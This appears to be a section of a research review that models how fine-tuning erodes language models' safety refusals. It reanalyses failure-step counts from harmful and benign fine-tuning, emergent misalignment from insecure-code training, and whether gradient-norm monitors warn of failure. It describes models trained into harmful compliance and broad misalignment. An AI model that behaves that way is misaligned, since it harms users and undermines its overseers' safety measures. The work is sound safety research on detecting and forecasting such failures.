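The schedule-based predictions are within about 8% of every measured count, over a thirtyfold range of learning rates. This is the best quantitative support for any prediction in the theory. The agreement depends somewhat on the planned length of the runs, which sets the length of the warm-up. The stated settings imply 1,000 steps, but some related runs in the paper lasted 2,597. With the longer schedule, the prediction at the lowest learning rate would be 216 instead of 308, and the other three would not change.

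The scaling works less well for LoRA, where higher learning rates brought failure forward by less than the theory predicts. When the same researchers used LoRA to train the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B on harmful answers, failure took 580, 236 and 193 steps at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. Based on the 580 steps at the lowest rate, the schedule-based predictions for the two higher rates are 131 and 90 steps, or 211 and 149 with the longer schedule.

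Even the good agreement for full fine-tuning doesn't establish that the drift is steady, because slowing or accelerating drift can give the same scaling. The result also comes from openly harmful training data. Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for benign data, where predicting the failure step would be more useful.

### What the spreads between runs can and cannot establish

The same counts contain much less information about how failure times vary. Rosati and colleagues tested the harmful fine-tuning runs every ten steps, and the relearning counts are consistent with the same spacing. A typical entry is 23 ± 5 steps. Three runs that all stopped at multiples of ten can only produce this entry if they stopped at 20, 20 and 30 steps, which is the smallest nonzero spread possible for three such runs.

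The actual crossings could have been at steps 20, 20 and 21, or at steps 11, 11 and 30. The standard deviation of the three crossing times could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 11 steps. Even with exact crossing times, three runs would be too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If failure times are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval from three runs extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it.

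Entries of 510 are censored, because each run ended after 510 steps whether or not the model had reached the target. This limit was three passes through the 1,020 training questions in batches of six. In the rows where every run lasted 510 steps, the average final score was always below 60%.

Censoring also explains the strangest entry, 223 ± 248 steps. The average final score for those three runs was 57.4%, so at least one never reached 60% and must have lasted the full 510 steps. The other two must then have stopped either both at step 80 or at steps 70 and 90. The 223-step average is therefore a restricted mean with a horizon of 510 steps and isn't close to the length of any of the runs. The standard deviation mostly reflects the gap between the two early crossings and the 510-step limit.

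If the two successful runs ended with equal scores, the reported average and spread imply final scores of about 61%, 61% and 50%. The third run stayed about ten points short of the target, although its learning rates added up to almost five times what the others had needed. A steady drift with a little gradient noise would be very unlikely to produce this, but a barrier or a resting level close to the threshold could. However, this case is one of about fifty combinations of model and learning rate, so it may be just the most unusual of them.

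An entry of 300 ± 181 has the same explanation. It comes from runs of 190, 200 and 510 steps, the last of which was censored.

In one case, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, three runs are enough to rule out failure by a rare escape over a barrier. The runs stopped at steps 280, 300 and 300. If failure required such an escape, waiting times would be roughly exponential, and with a mean of 293 steps, all three runs would stop between steps 271 and 300 only about 6 times in 100,000. These runs clearly drifted to failure, as expected with harmful training data.

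These runs can't test the more specific prediction that gradient noise determines the spread. If noise caused the standard deviation of about 11 steps at the lowest learning rate, the steady-drift model would predict a standard deviation of 2 to 3 steps at the highest. All three runs at the highest rate stopped at step 40. That result is consistent with the predicted spread, a somewhat larger one, or none.

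### Steady, slowing or accelerating drift

A refusal rate can fall suddenly without the drift accelerating. In the run that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured every two steps, a logistic link function implies that the safety coordinate moved by amounts proportional to 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8 in successive intervals, so it slowed down even during the steepest part of the curve. Because this calculation assumes the link function, it shows that acceleration isn't needed to explain the fall but doesn't rule it out.

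Wang and colleagues avoided that assumption by measuring the coordinate and the safety score separately. Over the run, their projection changed more slowly while the safety score fell faster. Neither a steady nor an accelerating drift matches the projection, though an accelerating drift matches the score. The best fit is a slowing drift with a link function that becomes steep late in the run. A falling learning rate could also have slowed the projection.

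This result doesn't necessarily contradict the fourth-power law in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, which predicts that movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of time. The sensitive directions may not be the danger directions that Wang and colleagues tracked.

Suppose a danger direction has a component of 0.995 along a harmless direction and 0.1 along a sensitive one. Let the weights move a distance $t$ along the first and $0.05t^2$ along the second. Between times 3 and 6, the projection onto the danger direction rises at an almost steady rate, from 3.03 to 6.15, while movement along the sensitive direction quadruples and the safety loss grows sixteenfold. A projection that grows steadily, or even slows, can therefore fail to show the movement that the law describes.

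LoRA also makes the law harder to refute cleanly. LoRA training usually starts with the matrix $B$ at zero, so the first changes to the weights can lie only in directions that the initial matrix $A$ allows. Researchers would have to recheck the law's assumptions about the full gradient for the two small matrices, including how far the gradient starts from the sensitive directions and how fast it turns. The product $BA$ also adds curvature because both matrices change during training.

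The papers also measure different outcomes over different periods. One score is a reward model's rating over thousands of steps, while the law gives a lower bound on the drop in log-probability early in training. A fair test would use full fine-tuning, project the weight changes onto the sensitive directions, and record the log-probability of safe answers every few steps.

### One hundred examples or five thousand

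Guo and colleagues provide a test over a longer range of training. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 100 or 5,000 everyday Alpaca examples, always for five epochs. Before some of these runs, they gave the models extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, averaged over two seeds.

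| Starting model | Full fine-tuning, 100 | Full fine-tuning, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
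| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With full fine-tuning, training on 100 examples took 25 steps and training on 5,000 took 1,250. In five of the six cases, the models were slightly less harmful after 1,250 steps than after 25. Nearly all of the damage must therefore come early, or depend on something other than the number of steps. A drift that slows toward a resting level fits this much better than a steady or accelerating one, unless the link function had already levelled off.

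Part of the decline in harmful answers may have occurred because the models became less able to give useful answers of any kind, rather than because they became safer. On MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%, the original Llama model fell from 69% to 28% after 5,000 examples. Qwen's score fell less, to about 51%.

With LoRA, harm was higher after 5,000 examples than after 100 in all six cases, so those models had not reached a resting level after 100 examples. The comparison with full fine-tuning is confounded, however, because the LoRA runs used four times the learning rate and a batch size of 32 instead of 20.

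Guo and colleagues report no checkpoints from within these runs. With a 50% threshold, every full fine-tuning run on 100 examples had failed by step 25 on average, but the failure could have happened at step 3 or step 23. The two LoRA results don't bracket a failure step either, because the 100-example and 5,000-example runs used different data.

### Curves that rise and fall

Under all three kinds of drift, the model should move toward failure and stay there, apart from noise, but some measured curves reverse direction. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benign datasets. They used LoRA for five epochs and tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts after every epoch. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and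 then fell. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, it ended close to its starting level.

The final checkpoint was usually the most accurate on the customer's task, so many companies would release it without noticing that an earlier checkpoint had crossed the failure threshold. A first-passage model with drift in one steady direction could at best predict the early crossing, but not the recovery.

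Some of the measured change in harmfulness comes from errors by the safety classifier, Llama Guard. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, the Qwen models often answered safety prompts with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Among the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on science questions, the most accurate had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%, but much of that increase is probably due to this mislabelling.

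The choice of judge can reverse the trend. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard detected less harm by epoch five than after epoch one, while a judge that checked whether the model had complied with the request detected more. A forecast fitted to one judge's curve would predict the wrong direction of change for the other.

Failed models can also recover quickly when trained on safety examples. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. This makes a high barrier between failed and safe models less likely. However, safety examples push the weights directly back toward refusal, so they are a weak test of what happens under continued training on customer data.

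### Sharp transitions in emergent misalignment

Researchers have looked for sudden changes most closely in emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. This is a different failure from the loss of refusal. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave bad answers to harmless questions, but its answers to openly harmful requests hardly changed. Studies of emergent misalignment can therefore suggest how abruptly fine-tuning can change behaviour, but not when refusal will fail.

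Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds each. They counted a checkpoint as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. These are the last safe steps for the five models that failed at least once:

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
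|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | no failure | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | no failure | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | no failure | 32 |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference from the secure-code model stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, and then grew sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein compare this with a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch. They say the study found that alignment makes up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degrades last, after changes in style and persona.

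The two seeds are too few to estimate a spread, but they differ more than Rosati and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning runs do. The failure step for Qwen3-235B roughly halved from one seed to the other, and three models failed with only one seed. Part of this difference comes from the definition of failure. Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not significant, and a significant 2.06 points with the other. The first run may have been approaching the threshold when training ended. The spacing of the checks is also uncertain, since the paper reports a check every five steps but all the safe steps in the table are multiples of four.

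The evidence for gradual change is at least as good. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased smoothly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so the same increase in misalignment could look abrupt when plotted against training steps but gradual against loss.

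They also varied the learning-rate schedule for one 32-billion-parameter model, using smooth declines, restarts and repeated cycles. At similar training loss, the schedules led to similar alignment scores, and the remaining differences shrank with more test questions. This suggests that training loss could measure progress toward failure within one dataset, much as the cumulative learning rate did in the earlier step counts.

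How abrupt a transition looks also depends on the scoring. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and a judge scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores of a model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 90 to 30. When the average is 60, only 2% of answers score below 30. At 45 it is 16%, and at 30 it is 50%. The share of misaligned answers stays close to zero for the first half of the decline and then rises steeply, even though the average falls at a constant rate.

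Training data can change the timing of failure more than the scoring method does. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned by their measure, on average after learning only 39% of the task. The test questions were partly about harm and safety, so bad medical advice was closer to what the test measured. In a first-passage model, the medical data produced a stronger drift along the measured coordinate from the start.

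A lower learning rate also reduced emergent misalignment, although that experiment has no intermediate checkpoints. For GPT-4o, training at 3% of the default learning rate reduced the difference in alignment from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 98% of the task performance. If only the cumulative learning rate mattered, the default run would have reached the same point after 3% of its steps, with nearly all of the task learned and about a quarter of the final misalignment. That is hard to reconcile with misalignment that appears only late in training, unless GPT-4o behaves differently from the open-weight models or the assumption about cumulative learning rate fails at high rates.

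### Whether a gradient peak gives useful warning

A signal shortly before an abrupt failure would be valuable to anyone monitoring a fine-tuning job. One candidate is the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, since recording it adds almost no overhead. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in a minimal LoRA setup, together with a clear spike in the gradient norm.

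Rao and colleagues looked for the same signal in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. They found no clear spike in the gradient norm within a phase, except one near step 200 that they considered spurious. The norm also jumped at about steps 700 and 1,400, but only because the training data had changed.

They also measured how sharply the path of the LoRA weights turned. At each step, they took the cosine between the direction to the weights five steps earlier and the direction to the weights five steps later, which is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it reverses. This measure also spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but not in the later phases, and it didn't match the misalignment scores. The comparison is imperfect because they measured turning in a minimal LoRA setup and behaviour in a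 larger one, but they report similarly inconsistent patterns in both.

A peak in the gradient norm was probably never going to be a reliable warning. The norm includes movement in every direction, and only a small part of it may affect safety. If the component along the safety coordinate makes up 1% of the squared norm, doubling that component raises the whole norm by only 1.5%, which ordinary batch noise would hide. A peak during the transition also comes too late, since a tester can recognize it only after the norm has started to fall.

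A projection onto a known harmful direction is a more promising signal because it excludes most of the irrelevant movement. Schreiber and Goldstein mention evidence that such a projection can detect emergent misalignment during training, but only in models with about 7 billion parameters. This is a considerable limitation because the only two models in their study that failed with both seeds had more than 200 billion.

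### Training data, LoRA settings and batch size

In a first-passage model, datasets differ mainly in their drift, so examples whose gradients point toward harmful behaviour should break refusal sooner. Guo and colleagues tested a related idea by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on these examples led to harmful answers on 52.7% of test prompts, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For the two versions with extra safety training, the rates were 54.2% compared with 83.0% for one, and 54.6% compared with 63.4% for the other.

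The effect is in the predicted direction, but even the least harmful examples broke refusal in every case. A second selection method gave a smaller benefit for two of the models, and for the third it produced more harmful answers than random selection did (70.6% against 63.4%). Initial gradient similarity therefore seems to affect how much damage fine-tuning does, but not to determine whether damage occurs. All these measurements were taken at the end of training, so they can't show whether the less harmful examples delayed failure by many steps or hardly at all.

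The average drift is sometimes toward safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27.0% of prompts before fine-tuning but only 8.5% after training on school mathematics. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset raised the rate slightly, from 5.1% to 6.9%. The rates after training are for the checkpoints with the best task accuracy. A forecast for one model can therefore predict the wrong direction of drift for another, even on the same data.

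Their study also varied two LoRA settings, the rank of the added matrices (16 or 64) and which parts of the model they modified. The scores varied too, but this variation can't be compared with a predicted spread in failure times because it comes from different settings, not different random seeds. The study didn't compare learning rates or batch sizes, and it first tested the models after a full epoch, when much of the rise in harmfulness had already happened.

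The predictions about batch size remain almost untested. Rosati and colleagues trained language models with batches of six, and Schreiber and Goldstein trained open-weight models on insecure code with batches of 128. The earlier comparisons by Qi, Zeng and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues measured harmfulness only at the end of training. Nobody seems to have measured whether doubling the batch size leaves the average failure step unchanged, as the SGD equation predicts, or lowers it by about 29%, as the noise-dominated approximation for Adam predicts.
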